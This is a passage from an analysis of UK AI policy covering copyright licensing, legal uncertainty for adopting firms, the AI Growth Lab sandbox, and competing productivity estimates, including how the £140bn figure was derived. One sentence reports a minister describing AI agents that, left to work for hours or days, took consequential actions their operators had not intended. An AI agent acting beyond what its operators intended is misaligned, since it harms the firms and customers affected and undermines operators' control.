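The technology trade body CCIA made a better argument in *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025). It said that raising the fixed cost of developing models, or adding separate costs in each country, makes the industry less competitive. If licences cost £20m, a company with £20bn in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up that has raised £10m could not. Most reported licensing deals are between large rights holders and large AI developers. This is a good reason to make licences easier for small companies to get, though it does not follow that they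 should be free.

Comparing the sizes of the two industries doesn't settle the question either. The creative industries contribute £146bn to the economy and AI companies £12bn, but £62bn of the creative total comes from software and computer services, which include many of those AI companies.

The case that looser copyright would increase adoption is weaker still. techUK itself argued that restricting training in the UK would only move the jobs and investment abroad, because developers would still train their models somewhere. If so, a British accountant could still subscribe to those models. The law does affect some users directly, such as a publisher that wants to adapt a model using other companies' articles. But stricter copyright is the option most likely to reduce adoption, because foreign developers might keep their best models out of the UK.

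### What firms that use AI have to work out

The UK has no single AI law. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety among the areas of existing law that cover AI. This approach avoids adding new rules, but each firm has to work out which existing ones apply.

A firm of conveyancers, who handle the legal side of buying a home, might want an AI tool to read property documents and flag problems.

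- **Liability.** If the tool misses a neighbour's right of way and the buyer loses £40,000, the buyer will normally claim against the firm. If the supplier's contract limits its liability to £5,000, the firm or its insurer has to find the other £35,000.
- **Data protection.** The documents contain personal information. The firm has to know where the supplier stores it, who can see it and whether the supplier will use it for training. If software alone makes a significant decision about someone, that person can ask for a human to review it.
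- **Professional rules.** Conveyancers must protect clients' confidentiality and supervise work properly. The firm has to decide how much of the tool's work a qualified person should check.

Law360's *AI-Powered Architects Must Be Wary Of IP Risks* reports experts' warnings that AI-generated building plans could infringe copyright if they mimic existing designs. The government proposes to remove the special protection for works that a computer creates without a human author. A shop whose logo came entirely from an image generator might then be unable to use copyright to stop a rival from copying it.

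The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, is preparing a code of practice on AI, but firms were still waiting for it when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) came out.

### Why uncertainty makes firms wait

A firm can sensibly delay an AI project even when it expects the project to make money. As an invented example, suppose the conveyancers' system costs £100,000 to set up and would save them £180,000, for a profit of £80,000. They think there is a one in four chance that a regulator will make them scrap it before it saves anything.

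- If they buy now, the expected profit is £35,000 (75% × £80,000 − 25% × £100,000).
- If they wait for guidance and buy only if it is favourable, the expected profit is £60,000 (75% × £80,000).

Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than £25,000. Guidance would help the firm even if the answer was no, because it would save the £100,000.

The loss depends on how much money the firm cannot get back. An office that tries a £20-a-month chatbot can cancel it, so it has little reason to wait for a regulator. Legal uncertainty should therefore delay expensive systems built around a firm's own work much more than ordinary chatbots. This may partly explain why many British firms use AI but few use it extensively, although the lack of an identified use is probably a bigger reason.

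There is little direct evidence on whether unsettled rules hold back investment. Luke Scanlon, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that businesses would be more likely to invest significantly if they knew who was liable when something went wrong. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports business complaints about slow approvals, inconsistent regulators and the risk of penalties if interpretations differ. Neither estimates the investment lost. In techUK's March poll, firms outside technology asked for lower energy costs much more often than for simpler rules on new technologies.

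Unsettled rules probably burden small firms most. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) cites survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend around eighteen times as much time per employee on regulation as medium-sized ones. The figures cover all regulation, but the reason for the gap also applies to AI: a firm of three people has to read much the same guidance as a firm of 100.

### What the AI Growth Lab can do

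The government's main answer to these problems is the AI Growth Lab. The UK government's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), published in October, proposed a scheme to let companies test AI products that current regulation hinders. The version Reeves promised in March is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can try a product on real customers for a limited time while regulators watch and some rules do not apply.

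For now, only an advisory version exists. It opened to applications on 3 August and brings the ICO together with three legal regulators, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab legal services* (2026). The four regulators can tell the conveyancers how current rules apply to their tool, but cannot change those rules. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026) states that taking part does not count as regulatory approval, so the conveyancers would still bear their risks, though they would know more about them.

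Hearing from four regulators at once is still useful, because many firms need an answer more than an exemption and it is cheaper than asking each regulator in turn. Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government's first AI Growth Lab* reported that other industries would follow legal services later in 2026.

The full version needs an Act of Parliament, and the timetable has slipped:

- In March, Reeves said the Business Secretary would legislate "soon".
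- In May, the government included a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech, its programme of new laws (Pinsent Masons' *King’s Speech*).
- In June, Reeves promised the legislation for the autumn.
- In September, Healey said the powers would be ready to use in 2027 (HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026)).
- On 25 November, the Bill was still only "proposed" (Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026)).

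The government expects to legislate for each sandbox after the Bill passes and before companies can apply to join it. Making a successful change permanent would take further legislation. A company that wants to test a product under different rules is therefore unlikely to start until well into 2027.

The lab would also do nothing about Ali and Walker's complaint. Under the original proposal, it could not relax intellectual property law, consumer protection, safety rules or workers' rights, according to RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*. These limits are sensible, because customers should not lose legal protection through an experiment they never agreed to.

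Ministers say sandboxes attract investment. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* reports that the government, while promoting its own Bill, claimed that schemes in Singapore and Canada had increased investor confidence and brought products to market sooner. Better evidence comes from Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority received a record number of applications for the second round of its AI sandbox, as Reeves told the June summit. This shows that companies want this kind of help, but not that it leads them to invest more.

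### Whether firmer rules would increase adoption

When the Lords discussed the AI Growth Lab in March, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes supported it but asked for one AI Bill covering every industry instead of separate pieces of legislation (Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026)). A single law could give firms one place to find the rules, but it could take years to pass, and firms might delay projects until they knew what was in it.

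The stronger argument for firm rules is that people buy products they trust. A care home may be more willing to use an AI tool for medication records if the supplier has to meet a safety standard and pay for its mistakes. Rules that made suppliers more careful could reassure some of the firms that told techUK's pollsters they worried about data security and privacy. Removing rules might worry them more. But no survey here has tested whether firms adopt more AI when rules are stricter.

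Recent incidents have made this argument more persuasive. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan told MPs in September that seizing the opportunity of AI required confidence in it. He described cases over the summer in which AI agents, left to work for hours or days, took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. A firm that lets an agent send payments or change customer records needs to know who is responsible if the agent does something unintended.

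The government has backed away from a law on the most advanced models. In September it left open whether to add further rules. In December, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that no one country could pass an AI law, and that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

Reynolds has a point, because Britain is a fairly small market and its firms depend heavily on American models. But he may be overstating the risk, since the EU has an AI law and the leading American developers still sell there, sometimes after a delay. His objection also does not apply to most of what users need. For example, few American developers would leave Britain if regulators told the care home who pays when its medication software makes a mistake.

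## How soon AI could raise productivity and output

AI will probably add little to UK output before 2030, and the government's best-known figure, £140bn, is a confusing guide to what could follow. Estimates of AI's effect over the coming decade range from almost nothing to a return to Britain's pre-2008 growth. Most use the same simple formula, so it is fairly easy to find the assumptions that make them differ.

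### From tasks to national growth

Economists usually start with three numbers: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can speed up, how much more productive it makes people at those tasks, and the share of firms that use it for them. Multiplying the three gives the effect on national productivity. Suppose AI can help with 40% of tasks, makes workers 30% more productive at them, and half of all firms use it:

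40% × 30% × 50% = 6%

When the 6% gain occurs depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. If 10% of firms use AI this way after three years and 25% after five, productivity would be 1.2% higher after three years and 3% higher after five.

The formula leaves out anything that isn't an existing task, such as a new medicine that AI helps to discover. It also assumes that time saved on one step speeds up the whole job, but a solicitor who drafts a claim in half the time may still wait months for a court date.

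### How the OECD reached 0.4 to 1.3 points

The estimate ministers rely on comes from the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries. Koopman reported that the Treasury cited it again at the October Budget. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) explain their method in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*.

The estimate of the gain per task comes from experiments in which some workers had AI tools. The gains ranged from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding, and the three most precise results averaged 30%. Experimenters tend to choose tasks that suit AI, so ordinary work may gain less, but the tools have improved since the experiments.

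To find the share of tasks AI could speed up, the researchers used scores for whether it could make each task in a US database of occupations significantly faster. The share was 50% to 80% in finance, IT, professional services and similar industries, and about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The five most exposed industries produce around 23% of output in the UK but only about 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany, which helps explain why the UK's estimated gain is among the highest in the G7.

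The adoption rate is the weakest input to the estimate for Britain. The researchers wanted to count only firms that use AI systematically in core business functions. They had no UK figure on that basis, so they predicted one from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. They then used the spread of earlier technologies to project that adoption would reach between 30% and about 60% of firms in the UK and three other G7 countries by 2034.

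| Scenario | AI spreads like | What AI can do | Added to yearly growth | Productivity after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 2023 language models | 0.39 points | 4.0% higher |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 2023 models plus extra software | 0.97 points | 10.1% higher |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 2023 models plus extra software | 1.27 points | 13.5% higher |

The precise rates and ten-year totals come from the government's explainer on AI Skills Boost. The totals compound the annual gains, so a gain of 1.27% a year multiplies productivity by 1.0127 each year for ten years.

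The gap between the slow and medium scenarios is about twice the gap between medium and fast, because in the medium scenario AI both spreads faster and can help with more tasks. None of the three scenarios combines slow adoption with more capable AI, though that looks at least as likely as any of them.

The formula gives a rough estimate for that combination. If the slow scenario has AI helping with 35% of tasks and another 25% of firms adopting it, multiplying those shares by the 30% gain per task gives 2.6%. Firms also invest in more equipment when they become more productive, which raises output per hour further. In *Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier OECD paper on the United States (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), this extra investment made the gain about one and a half times as large. The 2.6% then becomes 3.9%, or 0.4 points a year, which matches the slow scenario. If AI can help with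 55% of tasks and adoption stays the same, the gain is 6.2%, or about 0.6 points a year.

Even the slow scenario would require British firms to adopt AI quickly. Only 3% to 4% of those with ten or more employees used AI extensively in June 2026. That share would have to grow by about 30% a year to reach 30% by 2034, and by over 40% a year to reach 60%. The OECD counts firms that use AI in a core function, which is probably an easier test to meet than "extensive" use, so the true starting point may be higher.

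### Where the £140bn comes from

At the AI Adoption Summit in June, Reeves said that the OECD's range could mean up to £140bn of extra output by 2035. The UK economy produces about £3tn a year, so a 4% gain would be worth £120bn a year and a 13.5% gain about £400bn. Reeves's maximum of £140bn is therefore well below the top of the range and close to what the slow scenario would produce by the mid-2030s.

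The mismatch comes from the date. In its response to the AI Champions the same month, the UK government put the gain at £55bn to £140bn by 2030. A minister had given the House of Lords the same estimate in November 2025, according to UK Parliament records.

The explainer shows how officials calculated the 2030 figures:

1. They compounded the OECD's yearly gains to get the ten-year totals of 4.0%, 10.1% and 13.5%.
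2. They divided expected adoption in 2030 by expected adoption in the final year.
3. They multiplied each ten-year total by that fraction to get the gain by 2030.
4. They applied the result to a forecast of gross value added, a measure of output close to GDP.

In a £3tn economy, the upper estimate of £140bn is 4.7% of output, just over a third of the fast scenario's ten-year gain of 13.5%. The lower estimate of £55bn is 1.8%, a little under half of the slow scenario's 4.0%. So officials seem to have assumed that between a third and a half of the ten-year gain would arrive by 2030.

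Reeves therefore applied a 2030 figure to 2035, perhaps by mistake, which made the gain she claimed much easier to achieve. Adding £140bn by 2035 would require a little under 0.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, while adding it by 2030 would require extraordinarily fast growth for a few years.

The calculation also assumes that people will work as many hours as they would have without AI. If an insurer uses AI to handle the same claims with fewer staff, its productivity rises but its output doesn't. National output then grows only if those staff find other work.

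### Why other estimates are lower or higher

| Estimate | Added to yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 points |
| Office for Budget Responsibility | 0.2 points by 2030, up to 0.8 within ten years |
| BCG | 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | about 1 point |
| IMF, cited by the Tony Blair Institute | up to 1.5 points |

The figures for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel come from Filippucci and colleagues' summary of earlier work. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, introduced the version of the formula that the OECD adapted. His estimate for the United States is so low mainly because he multiplied by a much smaller share of tasks. He assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks and that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for less than a quarter of those within ten years, which leaves under 5% of all tasks. Philippe Aghion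 and Simon Bunel interpreted similar evidence more optimistically and also looked at the growth that followed earlier technologies.

BCG's *The UK's 1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* uses a similar formula but takes its task scores from workers' own reports. It also separates firms that buy general AI tools from those that adapt AI to their industry. Its £1tn headline figure is a total over a decade, whereas the government's £140bn is the gain in one year. The £1tn is based on a lower growth estimate than the OECD's.

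The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for each Budget, is the most useful check on ministers because they cannot choose its assumptions. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) estimated that AI's contribution would rise to 0.2 points by 2030, a smaller boost than computers and the internet gave before 2008. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the OBR thought the contribution could reach 0.8 points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade.

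If AI's contribution to annual growth rises in equal steps from nothing in 2025 to 0.2 points in 2030, it will have raised output by a total of 0.6% by then, or about £18bn a year. That is a third of the government's lowest estimate for 2030 and an eighth of its highest. The Treasury bases its Budgets on the OBR's forecast, so ministers are planning taxes and spending on a much more cautious view of AI than the one they quote in speeches.

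The OBR has barely changed its view since. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, forecasts that trend productivity growth will slow to 0.7% in 2027 because of energy prices, then rise to 1.1% in 2031. The OBR raised its forecast slightly because firms had invested more than expected, but it kept the same judgement about underlying efficiency, the part of growth where AI's effect would mostly appear.

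The OBR's forecast implies growth of about 0.9% a year in 2031 without AI. Adding the highest OECD estimate would raise that to 2.2%, roughly the average in the decade before the financial crisis. Adding the lowest would raise it to 1.3%, which would be welcome but hard for most people to notice.

The Bank of England's productivity forecast is close to the OBR's. In November 2025 the OBR said its medium-term forecast of 1.0% was at the top of a group of forecasts that included the Bank's and the IMF's. IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* put the Bank's forecast a little higher, about 0.1 points below the OBR's higher forecast from March 2025. Neither comparison isolates AI, but a forecaster who expects total productivity growth of about 1% can hardly expect AI to contribute 1.3 points.

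The Tony Blair Institute, one of the optimists, argues in *The economic case for reimagining the state* that rapid uptake of AI could bring in up to £40bn a year in extra tax within a decade. The OBR says productivity growth half a point above its forecast could cut annual borrowing by as much as £50bn. These potential gains are a good reason for ministers to want faster adoption, but not to spend the money in advance.

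### Why the gains may come late

Electricity took decades to transform factories. When American manufacturers began replacing steam engines in the 1890s, many installed one large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts. The economic historian Paul David argued that the big productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

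Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By the mid-1990s, according to Filippucci and colleagues, information technology was adding 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth.

The delay arises partly because reorganising work reduces output before raising it. Suppose an insurer with 100 staff produces £10m a year. Four of them spend two years redesigning how it handles claims, so annual output falls to £9.6m. From the third year, all 100 are back at their usual work and the new process raises output to £10.6m. Measured productivity falls by 4%, then rises to 6% above its original level, and the insurer doesn't recover the lost output until the fourth year. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

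The OECD's formula has no such dip. It allows for slow adoption, but each firm gets its full 30% gain as soon as it adopts AI. If reorganisation usually takes two or three years, the OECD's gains would arrive that much later than its adoption curves suggest.

Most British firms have not yet taken on the expensive work of redesigning how they operate. In a City AM column before the Mais lecture, *Reeves is betting big on AI, but does the public back her?*, Armstrong complained that firms were "sprinkling AI on problems" when the optimistic forecasts depend on that redesign. The surveys of job roles and revenue point to much the same conclusion.

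### Why AI could be faster than electricity

Firms can start using AI the day they subscribe, on computers they already own, whereas factories that adopted electricity needed wiring, motors and often a new building. The share of UK businesses using AI doubled from 15% to 30% in the two years to September 2026, according to the ONS data the OBR cites.

Unlike an electric motor, AI also improves after a firm has bought it. A subscription taken out in 2023 now gives access to a far more capable model. The OECD's task scores describe the models of 2023 and software built on them. Current models can do many more tasks and carry out longer ones on their own, so the OECD's estimate probably understates both the share of tasks affected and the gain on each.

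More capable AI might shorten the reorganisation too. If the insurer uses a chatbot to draft letters, it still has to redesign its claims department around the chatbot. An AI agent that can read a claim, check the policy and prepare the payment replaces several steps at once, so less redesign is needed. But it is harder to decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes, which may slow the insurer down again.

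The formula does not cover the most extreme possibility, which is AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. Filippucci and colleagues cite work by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek on such AI, which could make growth accelerate year after year. An average of past technologies is little use for predicting such growth.

The argument for fast gains is strong enough to make Acemoglu's 0.1 points look too low, but it gives weaker support for large gains by 2030. Cheap subscriptions have spread simple uses quickly, but the large gains depend on extensive use, which is still rare. A firm that starts reorganising in 2028 may have little to show for it by 2030, however good the models are. A result near the OBR's forecast therefore seems more likely this decade than the government's £55bn to £140bn, though the 2030s are much less certain.

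### What the 2026 productivity data show

UK productivity recently rose by over 2% in a year, according to HM Treasury, but AI may not be the cause. The OBR looked for signs of AI's effect by comparing industries. It reasoned that productivity growth should speed up first in the industries that produce AI and then in those that adopt it. Some of its figures for output per worker are below.

| Industry | Yearly growth, 2016 to 2019 | Yearly growth, late 2024 to mid-2026 |
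|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Accommodation and food | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Wholesale and retail | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Administrative and support services | 1.2% | −1.3% |

The rest of the table makes it hard to believe that the first two rows show an AI effect, though they look like one. Hotels and restaurants sped up almost as much as professional services, which few people would attribute to chatbots. Finance is among the heaviest users of AI in Britain, and Armstrong expected it to move fastest, yet its productivity has almost stopped growing. The OBR also warns that industry figures are volatile over short periods.

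By a rough calculation, AI's effect on productivity should still be too small to see. If the firms that use AI extensively produce 3.5% of output and have become 30% more productive at half their tasks, UK productivity would be about 0.5% higher (3.5% × 50% × 30%), spread over several years. Lighter users would add something, but AI is very unlikely to explain most of a 2% rise in a single year.

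Changes in measurement can easily hide an effect of that size. In September, the ONS published a new estimate of hours worked, which uses more sources and assumes that people take their full holiday entitlement. It counts fewer hours for the same output, which raises estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. That revision is three times the effect the OBR expects from AI in 2030. The new method was due to become the official one in November, too late for the Budget forecast.

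The revision also weakens part of Reeves's diagnosis in the Mais lecture. Britain still slowed down after 2008, but less than the old data suggested, and its productivity growth over the following decade was closer to that of similar countries. The revision hardly changed the figures for output and incomes. Growth in output per worker, which matters more for wages and tax revenue, was revised from 0.6% to 0.7% a year.

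A better test would compare firms in the same industry that adopted AI at different times, using their actual sales, staff and hours. Even that could overstate AI's effect, because well-run firms tend to adopt sooner and would probably have grown faster anyway.

### The AI Economics Institute

The AI Economics Institute, a joint unit of the Treasury and the science department that does research but does not set policy, could run this kind of test. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*, it will also study whether the gains from AI reach different regions, income groups and generations.

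Its chair is Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Acemoglu and James Robinson. He and Acemoglu have argued together that new technology does not automatically make most people better off. Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest in the table, so the choice of his close colleague suggests that Reeves wanted more than an endorsement of the £140bn figure.

The October Budget gives the institute a little under £8m a year, but its findings could lead to better use of far larger sums. For example, if it found that small firms gained little from short courses but a lot from trials, money could be moved from courses to trials.

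The institute's plans depend on good data. Reeves said that leading British businesses had pledged to share theirs, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would share information about how people in the UK use AI. This could show what surveys can't, such as which tasks people hand to AI. But the AI companies profit when people believe their products work, and the businesses that volunteer data may be the ones with good results to report. Combining the shared data with tax and payroll records would help correct for these biases.

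The AI Economics Institute's founding papers so far mainly set out questions. Its prospectus includes the question of how AI will change competition between firms, and distinguishes cheaper production of existing goods from entirely new products, which the usual formula leaves out. It also notes that Britain is a net importer of AI services and infrastructure. The institute's findings would be most useful before Healey's spending review in 2027, so it has little time to produce them.

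### When each measure could raise output

| Earliest likely effect | Measures | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Within months | Short AI courses; advisory AI Growth Lab; AI tools already in the NHS | Staff use what they have learned or been given |
| 2027 to 2030 | BridgeAI trials; industry adoption plans; £100m public services competition; full AI Growth Lab | Trials become regular use and other organisations copy them |
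| 2030s | Quantum computers; late-connected data centres; most Sovereign AI investments; technology training for school pupils | Construction, research or education finishes, then firms adopt the results |

The measures that could work soonest are mostly small. Suppose the £100m of BridgeAI grants led 1,000 firms to raise their output by £200,000 a year each. The £200m annual gain would be an excellent return on the grants, but less than 0.01% of the UK economy. The grants can matter nationally only if thousands of other firms copy the successful trials, so publishing what worked may be worth more than the trials.

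Public services may benefit early from AI without adding much to measured output. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report says that AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. Earlier diagnoses help patients but may add little to GDP.

Building data centres adds to output before they run any AI. The boost is smaller than the headline investment because imported chips do not count as British production. If £6bn of the spending on a £10bn campus goes on foreign equipment, at most £4bn adds to UK output, and most of that stops when construction ends.

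The quantum money is the biggest sum in the March package and also the slowest to have an effect. Medicines are slow as well, because even if Isomorphic Labs designs a good drug next year, clinical trials typically take most of a decade.

Some of this spending makes more sense as insurance against losing access to foreign AI. In a 2026 paper on AI and UK growth, the IMF found that even moderate disruption to Britain's access to foreign models could cause large losses of output, so investing in domestic AI has value even if it never raises growth. The IMF considered a lack of skills and unclear rules the most pressing constraints on growth, and wanted the government to give more priority to addressing them. Better skills and clearer rules could start to help within a few years, sooner than a quantum computer and possibly sooner than a new data centre.

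On the OBR's timetable, most of the plan's possible benefits would arrive after the next general election. This gives ministers a reason to favour announcements over the slow work of helping firms reorganise.
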